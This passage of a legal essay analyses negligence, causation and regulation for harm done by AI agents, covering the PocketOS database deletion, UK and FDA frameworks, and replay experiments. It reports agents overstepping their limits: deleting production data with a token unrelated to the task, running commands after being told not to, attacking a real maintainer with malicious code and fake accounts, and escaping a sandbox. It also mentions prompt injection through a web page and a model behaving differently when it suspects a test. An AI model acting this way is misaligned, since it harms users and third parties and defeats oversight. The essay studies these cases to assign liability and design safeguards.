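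Abungu also compares his proposal to cases in which courts shifted the burden of proof because the defendant's conduct had made evidence hard to obtain. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a California motel's pool, and nobody saw how it happened. The law required a lifeguard or a warning sign, and the motel had provided neither. The court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths. The comparison works well for a developer that failed to keep logs, but less well for one that merely used a neural network, because doing so breaks no law.

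### What Abungu would change

Abungu proposes that courts keep foreseeability rules that already help plaintiffs, replace detailed inquiries at the duty stage with broad categories, and leave breach and proximate cause to juries much as they do now. He limits the proposal to personal injury claims against developers of agents that can carry out several steps with little or no human oversight. Tort law has traditionally protected people's bodies more strongly than their money, which he sees as a reason to start with personal injury.

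At the duty stage, the change would vary by state. Oregon's courts effectively presume that harm is foreseeable, so Abungu would leave their approach unchanged. In Iowa and Nebraska, which follow the Restatement, he would let only extraordinary policy reasons, such as national security, defeat a duty. A developer's claim that AI benefits healthcare would not be enough. In states like New York, judges would treat personal injury as foreseeable whenever it results from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). The cardiac patient's estate would clear the duty stage in all of these states.

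These categories are so broad that it is hard to think of an injury they leave out. Suppose the scheduling agent breaks into another hospital's computer to free an operating room there, and a patient at that hospital dies because her operation is cancelled. Her death would be a physical injury through misalignment or malfunction, so the developer would owe her a duty, even though in 2024 it might have had little reason to guard against such a break-in. The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents have since made the danger easier to foresee, but under Abungu's rule the duty would exist even if nothing like them had happened.

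Legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating worry more generally about negligence duties without foreseeability, arguing that liability for harms people could not foresee is unfair and will not make them more careful. Abungu replies that his proposal would only move the issue to a later stage, where a developer that had properly tested and monitored its agent could still win on breach or proximate cause. He adds that the threat of a lawsuit may encourage general precautions, such as using more transparent models, even when nobody can foresee the particular harm.

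Abungu's reply answers the objection about fairness better than it answers a practical objection about cost. Trials are expensive, so even a careful developer may settle if it expects to face one. Jurors also know when they judge the developer that harm occurred. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. If a judge has already ruled that "injury through malfunction" was foreseeable, jurors may not realise that this settled only whether the developer owed a duty. The judge could reduce the risk by telling them to consider what a reasonable developer would have done about urgent patients before the death.

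### Foreseeable to whom

Whether an AI error was foreseeable can depend on whose foresight is at issue, which explains much of the apparent conflict between Selbst and Abungu. Selbst argued in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that many AI errors are unforeseeable. Abungu takes what looks like the opposite view, but relies on an article that Selbst co-wrote. A hospital clerk who sees only the finished timetable may have no way to spot that one patient is in the wrong place, while the developer can test the agent on thousands of imaginary patients before any hospital uses it. A court could reasonably find that the developer could have foreseen an error that the clerk could not.

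The hospital falls between the two. It may not understand the model, but it knows which patients cannot wait and can require a surgeon's approval before the agent moves them. The patient has the least control. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous vehicle with a patient who does not know that the hospital is using AI in her care. The driver can pay attention or decline to use the feature, but the patient cannot protect herself because she is unaware of the risk.

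Some scholars are more pessimistic about negligence. Yavar Bathaee asks how a reasonable person could foresee what an AI will do if the people who built it cannot. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland argue that developers and operators cannot know which tests or safeguards would be enough, and that an AI's unforeseeable actions often break the causal link. These arguments have some force for a general-purpose agent with access to many systems, but they are weak in the cardiac case, where a simple approval step would have worked whatever the cause of the error.

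Abungu, Herbosch and Gabriel Weil all think an AI's opacity should not protect its developer. Herbosch thinks existing law can cope if it is refined in targeted ways and courts ask about the category of harm. Weil, whose 2024 paper Abungu discusses, wants courts to interpret foreseeability broadly when they decide proximate cause. A developer would be liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Weil accepts that courts may disagree about complex alignment failures and malicious misuse, which are harder to predict than ordinary errors.

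Abungu proposes no change to proximate cause because he thinks juries already give both sides a fair chance on that question. But he accepts that a claim can fail at that stage if the harm came about through "an unexpected chain of events", and adaptive agents are quite likely to produce one. Some courts have held that an injury was foreseeable even after a very odd chain of events, as in *Bunting v. Hogsett*, where a collision sent a railway engine round a circular track until it struck a passenger in a second crash. Plaintiffs cannot rely on every jury to accept such a chain, though. In California, where judges already decide duty in general terms, Weil's change would probably help the cardiac patient's estate more than Abungu's would.

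### Measuring how consistent an agent is

A developer that calls its agent unpredictable can test that claim. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues argue in *Position* that existing research on AI systems' autonomy, complexity and adaptability can help courts identify categories of foreseeable harm and the reasonable steps developers can take against them. One way to obtain this evidence is to give an agent the same task many times and see how often it makes a mistake and whether it makes the same mistake each time.

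Suppose a developer tests a scheduling agent on the records of 1,000 urgent patients, ten times each, and finds 200 wrongful postponements in 10,000 runs, an error rate of 2%. The errors could be completely consistent, with the same 20 patients postponed every time, or completely random, with every patient having a 2% chance of postponement in each run.

| Invented test results | Same patients every time | Errors at random |
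|---|---|---|
| Patients wrongly postponed at least once in ten runs | 20 | About 183 |
| Error rate for a single run | 2% | 2% |
| Error rate if the agent plans three times and the majority decides | 2% | About 0.12% |

If the agent always fails the same 20 patients, the developer can look for something they have in common, such as a rare diagnosis or a missing test result, and correct the problem or warn hospitals. Planning three times would not help, because the agent would make the same mistake each time. If the errors are random, the developer cannot predict which patient will be next, but a majority vote among three plans would prevent about 94% of the errors. That figure assumes that errors in separate runs are independent, whereas a real agent would probably fall somewhere between the two patterns.

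A consistent agent can therefore still be unsafe. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a developer can reduce that randomness. The agent will then behave more consistently, but it may repeat the same bad decision. The developer would need to measure how often the agent errs and how much its answers vary, and repeat the tests whenever the model or the instructions change. Tests on one hospital's records may also miss problems that another hospital's data would cause.

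Repeated runs would also give a jury better evidence than the developer's word on whether an error was foreseeable. If the agent had wrongly postponed 183 different test patients, the developer would have known that it sometimes postponed people who could not wait. If the developer had never run such tests, a jury applying Hand's formula would probably hold that against it, because 10,000 runs on dummy records are a small burden compared with a death.

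## The UK legal statement of July 2026, applied to a deleted database

England has no statute like California's, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects English judges to reach much the same result. In its legal statement of 7 July 2026, the taskforce considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. An incident from the previous April shows how hard this test can be to apply when several companies are involved. A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. When the firms' customers arrived the next morning, there was no record of their bookings.

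### A statement that binds nobody

Lavy and colleagues, six technology barristers, wrote the statement with advice from eight other lawyers and academics, and the taskforce consulted the public on a draft early in 2026. The Law Gazette reported Vos as saying that it would bring certainty to an area where few cases had reached the courts. Judges don't have to follow the statement, though they may well take notice of it. Mills & Reeve note that it includes a warning not to rely on it in any particular case. Whittaker, who sat on the expert group for the statement, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

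Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the taskforce's definition of AI as "technology that is autonomous", whereas California's definition depends on whether a system infers its outputs from its inputs. Under the British definition, all AI is autonomous, so if autonomy alone excused the people behind a system, nobody would be liable for harm caused by AI. A defendant therefore has to point to something more, such as how strange the system's conduct was.

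### Criminals, children and agents

Someone else's free decision often breaks the legal link between a defendant's conduct and a harm. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the taskforce's example of a knife manufacturer, which presumably knows that some people misuse knives but is not generally liable when a criminal does. A developer or deployer is similarly unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the company to be liable.

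The victim of a stabbing can sue the criminal, but nobody can sue an agent, which is a reason to treat the two differently even though an agent's act also looks rather like a decision. According to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), the taskforce compares AI with a child instead. A child's act does not usually break the causal link, even if it was deliberate. Someone who leaves matches beside a six-year-old cannot escape liability for the fire just because the child chose to strike one.

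The comparison with a child supports holding somebody liable better than it shows what they should have expected. Adults know roughly what a six-year-old may do with matches, but the companies behind a new agent may still be finding out what it will do with a password. Liability therefore depends heavily on the exception for unforeseeable acts and, as in California, on how broadly a court describes the "kind" of act.

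Misuse and autonomy can also overlap. Suppose a criminal hides an instruction in a web page, and an agent that reads the page wipes its owner's database. The criminal wanted the deletion, but the agent carried it out using permissions its owner had given it. A court might not have to decide which category applies, because a developer may be liable even under the more lenient rule for misuse if it could and should have blocked hidden instructions.

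Huberman would make companies vicariously liable for their machines, as they are for employees. The taskforce rejects this for English law, because one person can be vicariously liable only for a wrong committed by another legal person. But some duties remain with whoever owes them, however carefully they choose their tools. A hospital must treat its patients safely, so it is likely to be liable when a diagnostic tool harms a patient, even if it used the tool carefully.

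### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

The main accounts come from two people with something at stake. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after the deletion. He blames both the coding tool and the cloud host, Railway. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after the company had recovered the data.

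On 24 April 2026 PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, to run Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where programmers test changes. It found login details that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database on Railway. This required an access token, which works like a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command and Railway deleted the production database, which Crane says took nine seconds.

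The rental firms opened on Saturday without their recent bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild their records from card payments, calendars and emails, and restored the rest from a three-month-old backup. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). The loss was therefore mostly the disruption and emergency work of about three days, so any claim would be much smaller than Crane must have feared when he wrote his post.

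The two accounts differ on several points that would matter in court.

| | Crane, the next day | Abdelwahab, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Nobody could limit what a Railway token was able to do | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup process did not make the choice obvious |
| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went too | Railway also kept disaster backups offsite; the deletion made backups look unavailable |
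| Chance to undo | None | 48 hours on the dashboard, none by the route the agent used |

Both accept that this token had far more power than its purpose required and that Railway had not made this clear.

Crane puts much weight on what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken every principle it was given. This is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because the model wrote it afterwards, in answer to an angry question. The record of the commands would be much better evidence. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so read literally, the rule did not cover it.

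### What each company knew and could have done

To apply English law, assume that it governs all the contracts and that the companies are all in England.

PocketOS was the user, and it knew that the agent could run commands on a machine that held access tokens. Crane says he would never have stored that token there if he had known what it could do. Railway did warn in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and a recent copy kept with another company would have limited the damage.

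These omissions could reduce PocketOS's damages, because contributory negligence is a partial defence in English law. Pinsent Masons quote the taskforce's examples of a user who does not follow a system's instructions and warnings, and one who fails to step in when errors first emerge. The second example would hardly apply here, since nobody could have stepped in within nine seconds.

PocketOS might also be a defendant. Its customers paid it to look after their bookings, and English law normally implies a promise of reasonable care into such a contract. It could not defend itself simply by blaming Cursor's agent, because a careful company might have kept a newer backup whatever tools it used.

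Cursor's maker knew more about what could go wrong. Crane says that in December 2025 one of the company's employees publicly acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to stop an agent from changing anything until the user approves. In that case, a user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. Cursor also advertised guardrails that "can stop" actions likely to destroy production systems. The company could have made its program, rather than the model, stop and ask a human before running any command that deletes remote data.

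The taskforce's medical example fits Cursor fairly well. A company that builds an application for reading scans may owe a duty of care if it should have known that errors were likely, would harm patients and would be hard for radiologists to detect. A user likewise has little chance of catching a dangerous command when an agent works quickly. But Crane does not say whether PocketOS had switched on Plan Mode or any setting that required approval. If PocketOS had turned such a setting off, Cursor's case would be much stronger.

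Anthropic had less direct control, since it could not see the misplaced token or change Railway's deletion rules. It could have trained the model to ask before doing anything irreversible, and coding agents were already known to sometimes delete things without permission. According to Freshfields, the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models are usually less likely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. That gives Anthropic little protection here, because writing and running software is one of the main uses of its models. Its better argument is that it could reasonably leave approval steps to the companies that build tools around the model. PocketOS would also have trouble suing Anthropic in negligence for purely economic loss, and it may have had no contract with Anthropic if it got the model through Cursor.

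Railway had neither built nor deployed the agent, so the taskforce's rule on autonomous acts does not apply to it directly. A claim against Railway would be an ordinary claim about a cloud service. Railway had given human customers 48 hours to undo a deletion on its dashboard, which suggests it knew that people delete volumes by mistake. It was also inviting AI agents to use its service. It had promoted a new connection for them the day before, according to Crane, but this agent did not use that connection.

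Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts relied on the older route to carry out any authorised command at once. This reasonably justifies immediate deletion for scripts that programmers have written and tested, but less so once agents write their own commands. Keeping a deleted volume for two days takes only some storage, and Railway extended the 48-hour delay to this route within days of the incident. Railway's chief executive told Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

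### What the contracts would change

Lavy and colleagues expect contracts to settle most disputes between companies in an AI supply chain. A contract can protect a customer more than negligence law would, including against purely economic losses. For example, a host that promises daily backups is liable for failing to make them even if it was careful. If Cursor's advertising made false claims about its guardrails that persuaded PocketOS to buy, PocketOS might sue for misrepresentation, though Cursor would stress that it said "can stop", not "will stop".

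Contracts can also limit what the customer recovers. Suppose the loss was £100,000, Railway and Cursor both carelessly caused it, and the court reduces the damages by 30% for PocketOS's own carelessness. In England, each defendant liable for the same loss normally owes the full damages, here £70,000, whereas Tesla owed only its percentage of the compensation in *Benavides*. PocketOS could collect the full £70,000 from Railway, which would then ask the court to make Cursor contribute a fair share.

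If Railway's terms capped its liability at £5,000 (again an invented figure), PocketOS would have to claim the other £65,000 from Cursor. Cursor could not recover any of that from Railway, because the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 limits what one defendant can recover from another to the amount of the cap. If Cursor's terms had a similar cap, PocketOS would bear most of the loss. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a court disregard a cap on liability for negligence if it is unreasonable, though courts are less willing to do so when both sides are businesses with similar bargaining power.

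If no contract covers a loss and nobody was at fault, the loss stays with whoever suffered it. Strict liability would not change this. According to Freshfields, the taskforce thinks the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI mainly when it is built into a physical product.

### Replaying the task

A claimant also has to pass the but-for test, by showing that the loss would probably not have happened if the defendant had acted properly. A 48-hour period for reversing deletions would clearly have prevented the loss, whatever had led the agent to order the deletion, because Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. It is much harder to judge whether a stricter written rule would have prevented it. An approval step is also hard to judge, because a busy programmer might have clicked "yes".

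Mandagere reports that in such cases the taskforce thinks experts may be able to fill the gap with evidence "obtained through experimentation". For an agent, the obvious experiment is to replay the task. An expert restores the files, instructions and conversation as they stood just before the missing safeguard would have taken effect. The expert then connects the agent to imitation services, so that it cannot do damage, and lets it continue. The agent may act differently each time, so the expert has to run the task many times both with and without the safeguard.

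In an invented example, the agent deletes the database in 40 of 100 replays without the safeguard and in 10 of 100 with it. The chance that the safeguard would have averted the actual deletion is:

(40 − 10) ÷ 40 = 75%

The calculation divides by the 40 replays that ended in deletion, not all 100, because the deletion really happened. The safeguard would have prevented 30 of those 40, or 75%. To pass the test, a safeguard has to cut the rate of harm by more than half, so the claimant succeeds on this point. If the safeguard had reduced the deletions only to 25, the figure would be 37.5% and the claimant would fail, although a company might be foolish not to use a precaution that prevents more than a third of such accidents.

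The figure of 75% depends on several assumptions:

- The replays resemble the real task. The expert needs the same version of the model, the same instructions and files, and imitation services good enough that the agent does not behave differently.
- Nothing distinguishes the real task from the other harmful replays. If the log showed that the programmer had approved every request that day without reading it, an approval step would have been less likely to help than the average suggests.
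- The safeguard never causes a deletion that would not otherwise have happened. If it sometimes does, 75% is a minimum, because some of the 10 deletions would be new ones and the safeguard must have prevented more than 30 of the original 40.
- There are enough replays. With 100 of each kind, the 95% margin of error runs from about 53% to 87%, which is only just enough for the claimant. With 20 of each and the same rates, it would run from zero to about 94%.

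The results also depend on where the replays start. An agent that deletes a database once in 10,000 ordinary tasks may do so in 40 of 100 replays that start just after it has found the token. To test an approval step, the expert should start at that late stage, because the court is asking about this deletion, not the agent's general record. To test a narrower token, the expert would have to start when the agent began looking for a token, since it might have found another.

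PocketOS may not be able to run these tests itself, because the model and some of the logs belong to other companies. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), the Court of Appeal held that when a defendant's breach makes something hard to prove, a judge should view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The taskforce suggests that this approach could help someone harmed by an AI system whose developer should have recorded certain inputs but did not.

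### When the but-for test is too strict

English courts occasionally relax the test. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos. The workers developed a cancer caused by asbestos, but doctors could not determine whose asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords allowed the claims because each employer had materially increased the risk. The taskforce thinks a court might likewise take a different approach to causation if the opacity of AI makes it scientifically impossible to establish what would have happened otherwise.

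This would be a considerable extension, and the need for it seems weaker with agents than it was with the workers. Nobody can rerun a worker's career without one employer's asbestos to see whether he still falls ill, but an expert can rerun an agent's task a thousand times. The argument for the extension is stronger if the developer has deleted the model, or if the agent has rewritten its memory so often that nobody can restore the state it was in at the time.

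The final statement also discusses material contribution to damage, which the draft did not cover. According to Mishcon de Reya, this applies when several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no party's contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The claimant then only has to show that a party materially contributed to the damage.

This principle probably wouldn't be needed for PocketOS, because each failure passes the but-for test by itself. The database would have survived if Railway had allowed a delay, and also if the agent had never found the token. The principle would be needed if an agent stopped only when at least two of three companies' monitoring systems raised an alarm, and all three companies carelessly failed to raise one. Each company could truthfully argue that its own alarm would have changed nothing, so all three would escape liability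 under the but-for test. The principle exists to prevent that sort of result.

### Telling an agent that the target is real

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has replayed a real incident in much this way. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was taking a hacking test at the institute when it attacked the maintainer of a real software project who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. The model described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. One possible explanation for the attack was that the model didn't know they were real and would have stopped if it had.

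*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has already done. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet connection was real, and replayed the task from there. Another program imitated the internet, so the replays could not harm anyone. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay.

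The researchers then added a section to the summary instructing the model not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12%).

On these figures, telling the model that its target was real had no chance of preventing the attack, while explicitly banning the attack had about an 88% chance. A claimant who complained only that nobody had told the agent its target was real would therefore fail the but-for test, but one who complained that nobody had banned the attack could pass it. A ban that fails in one run in eight is still inadequate as the only precaution against irreversible harm. A company should include one because it takes very little effort to write, but it should also limit what the agent can do.

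These rates do not apply directly to PocketOS. The institute had switched off some of the safeguards against hacking, and the model was doing a hacking test. The new information was also in a summary, whereas such instructions would usually come from the user or the developer. PocketOS's agent used an older model and was doing ordinary programming. Newer models also did better. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did not attack at all in these replays, though Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected that someone was testing its conduct.

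Even so, the model's answers differed from its behaviour, so a company cannot check that an agent will follow a rule by asking whether it understands the rule. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it did not, the reasons it wrote down were mostly practical obstacles, such as a blocked email connection, rather than the harm it might do.

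That favours precautions that work whether or not the agent follows its instructions. Crane reached the same conclusion from his loss, calling an agent's instructions "advisory, not enforcing". Now that the institute has published its results, a company will find it harder to defend relying only on written warnings.

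## US medical device rules that approve a system's future changes in advance

In most of the cases so far, people identified the right precaution only after an agent had caused harm. US law lets the manufacturer of a medical device agree on some precautions with a regulator beforehand. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether many devices can be sold, can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes how the manufacturer intends to change the device later, how it will test each change, and what could go wrong. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

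FDA normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). This approach suits a hip implant better than software that its manufacturer wants to retrain every year. In 2019 FDA proposed plans that would let it approve a device's future changes in advance, and Congress authorised them in December 2022.

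### What a manufacturer puts in the plan

Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer needs no new application for a change that is "consistent with" an approved plan. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot get a weak product approved by promising to improve it. FDA may set performance requirements for the changed versions and require the manufacturer to give notice if the device does not work as intended.

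FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), like the December 2024 edition it replaced, divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes. FDA recommends a limited number, each specific enough to test, and asks whether people or software will make them and whether every hospital will get the same version. The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and the procedure for releasing an update. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

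In the impact assessment, a manufacturer has to describe possible harms specifically enough to match them with tests. A court needs roughly the same level of detail to decide what was foreseeable. Because the manufacturer has to write its description before anyone is hurt, hindsight cannot distort it.

The guidance is not legally binding, but an authorised plan constrains its manufacturer. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell. FDA may then have it seized or ask a court to stop the sales.

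### Software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that examines chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's queue. It works only with certain X-ray machines. Under the plan, the manufacturer may retrain it to catch more misplaced tubes and may extend it to new machines if it performs as well on them as on the old ones.

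| Change | New application? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new X-rays, which raises the share of misplaced tubes it catches to the planned level | No | The change is in the plan and passed its tests |
| Adding an X-ray machine on which it performs as well as before | No | The change is in the plan and passed its tests |
| The same retraining, tested against a different standard for the right answer | Yes | The change is in the plan, but the manufacturer did not follow the protocol |
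| Detecting collapsed lungs in the same images | Yes | The change is not in the plan, however accurate the program is |

The third row adapts an example that FDA gives for ventilator software.

FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the plan sets a minimum of 90%. Before adding a machine, the manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that the program catches at least that share of misplaced tubes on the machine's images. In a test on 400 X-rays with misplaced tubes, the program catches 376, or 94%. The 95% confidence interval starts at about 91%, so the machine passes. If the program caught 94 of only 100 such X-rays, the success rate would be the same, but the interval would start below 90% and the machine would fail. The manufacturer would then have to collect more images before releasing the update.

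The version used for comparison also matters. If every update may be two percentage points worse than the one before, five updates can take a program from 94% to 84% without failing a test. In FDA's example of a patient monitor, the manufacturer compares each new version with the original device, so a second two-point loss would fail. Similarly, when a new device reaches the market by being "substantially equivalent" to an older one, Congress requires the manufacturer to compare it with the older device as FDA cleared it, without any later changes made under a plan.

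The manufacturer of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has updated it under a plan approved in advance. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for overall accuracy as the original. The manufacturer also used each patient's data in only one stage of training or testing, and checked that the update did no worse for particular groups of patients.

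### How many devices have plans, and whether any learn in use

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168, or 16.7%. The two counts are hard to reconcile, but inconsistencies in FDA's records may partly explain the difference. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* identified 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, and for nine of them FDA's database disagreed with the device's own public summary. It also counted 170 devices with plans across all specialities,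 including devices without AI.

A plan may cover software that updates itself automatically, though FDA suggests that the manufacturer limit how far these updates can go. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the market were all "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not change in use. It is unclear whether FDA has authorised a continuously learning device since. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes most current devices as using fixed algorithms. So in practice, manufacturers mostly use the plans for learning that happens between versions, which they can test before patients are exposed to it. The plans would be much harder to apply to Matthias's lifts, which learned while people were riding in them.

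The EU AI Act allows similar planning for high-risk systems. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a provider will need a new conformity assessment, the Act's check that a system meets its requirements, after any "substantial modification". Changes that the provider defined during the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation are exempt, but the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 15 will also require providers to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible, and to take measures against any that remain. Such a loop could form if the feeding-tube program learned from radiologists' reports and radiologists looked less carefully at X-rays it had not flagged. Some of the misplaced tubes it missed would then enter its training data as correctly placed, and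 it would learn to miss more.

### Agents that change without an update

FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that also covers agents, and asked for comments on how to regulate such devices. The agency is considering change control plans as one option, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It also asks how a manufacturer should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying model, and whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that in her experience FDA's device centre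 has been reluctant to make that trade.

General-purpose agents fit the present scheme badly. A planned change must be specific and keep the device within its intended use, but people buy a general-purpose agent because they have not decided on all its uses. The same agent may repair software and then negotiate with a supplier, and it chooses a new method each time. A manufacturer could still plan and test a new version of the model, but most of the variation in the agent's behavior arises without a new version.

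"Runtime behavioural drift", a term Reed and colleagues take from Nannini and colleagues, makes this worse. For example, an agent that handles refunds for an online shop might keep notes on what works. It approves a few doubtful claims, the customers reply warmly, and it notes that generosity prevents complaints. Two months later it is refunding almost everyone. Nobody has retrained the model or rewritten its instructions, so there was no new release to prompt the shop to repeat its tests. Lenz points out the same weakness in the FDA's quality rules, under which a design change after release triggers new checks, but generative AI may drift without a design change.

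Reed and colleagues add that one breach by an agent reveals little about whether that agent, or a similar one, will repeat it. A regulator who studied the shop's refunds might therefore learn little about what the agent would do next.

### Fixing the limits instead of the method

The shop can reply that it can limit its losses without predicting the agent's reasoning. Its payment system can refuse any refund that is over £100 or would take the day's total above £2,000, unless an employee approves it. However the agent's habits change, unapproved refunds then cannot exceed £14,000 between weekly reviews. In Hand's formula, drift makes the probability of a loss uncertain, but the cap fixes the largest possible loss, so the shop can still decide which precautions are worth their cost. Such a limit controls the agent without anyone having to watch it, which answers part of Matthias's argument,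 since he was worried about machines that work too fast for a human to supervise.

In a change control plan for an agent, the deployer could list the tools and accounts the agent may use, the most it may spend, and the actions that need human approval. The agent could change its methods freely within those limits, but raising a limit or adding a tool would require new tests and perhaps a regulator's consent, and replacing the model might too. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that even FDA's plans are not blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

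The deployer could also set a minimum level of performance and test the agent with all its accumulated notes. Suppose the refund agent wrongly decided 2% of claims when the shop approved it. Each week the shop gives a copy of the agent 200 invented claims and suspends the agent if the copy gets ten or more wrong. If the true error rate is still 2%, chance alone will trigger a suspension less than once in two years on average. If the rate has risen to 8%, a single week's test has about a 96% chance of detecting the rise. *Evaluating Transparency* found no such trigger for retraining a device in the public summaries of the radiology plans.

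If one AI system checks another, someone has to check the first system too. FDA's discussion paper raises this problem, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which proposes an independent clinical evaluation whenever a manufacturer uses an AI judge to choose an update.

Limits work only if the agent cannot bypass them, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox. The shop's cap is safer because the payment system enforces it, but an agent that could break into that system could also bypass the cap.

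An agent can also do harm without exceeding its permissions. MJ Rathbun's operator could have listed exactly what the agent was allowed to do, and "publish blog posts" would have been on the list. For an agent with a web browser and a programmer's access to a company's computers, the list may be too broad to help anyone choose precautions. The method is therefore easiest to extend to agents with a narrow job, and the deployer, which knows the job, is usually better placed than the developer to write the plan.

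### What a breach of the plan would prove

Suppose the manufacturer of the feeding-tube program tests an update on fewer X-rays than its plan requires and releases it. The program fails to flag a misplaced tube, and the X-ray stays in the queue. Liquid food enters the patient's lung, and she sues.

The plan would help her show that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer had assessed the risk of a missed tube in writing, so it could hardly call one unforeseeable, and it had skipped a precaution it committed to take. American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself. They disagree about whether this applies to the federal device rules, which private individuals cannot enforce directly, but a jury could at least consider the breach as evidence of negligence.

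The breach would not prove that the manufacturer caused her injury. If the update would have passed the full test, the manufacturer would have released it anyway and she would still have been injured. If it would have failed, the hospital would still have been using the earlier version, and the patient would have to show that this version would have flagged her X-ray in time. That is fairly easy to check for locked software. An expert can run each version on the image once, because each will normally give the same answer every time, whereas an agent might have to be replayed hundreds of times.

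The breach must also relate to the harm. If the manufacturer had tested the update properly but forgotten to tell hospitals about a new compatible machine, its breach would be unrelated to the missed tube, as with the dropped gun in Zipursky's example.

Following the plan also does not prove that the manufacturer was careful. A program that meets a 90% floor may still miss one tube in ten. American courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. A manufacturer that heard of repeated misses at one hospital and did nothing could be negligent even if it followed its plan. Under strict product liability, it could be liable even if it was careful. In the EU, strict liability will extend to defects caused by a manufacturer's later updates.

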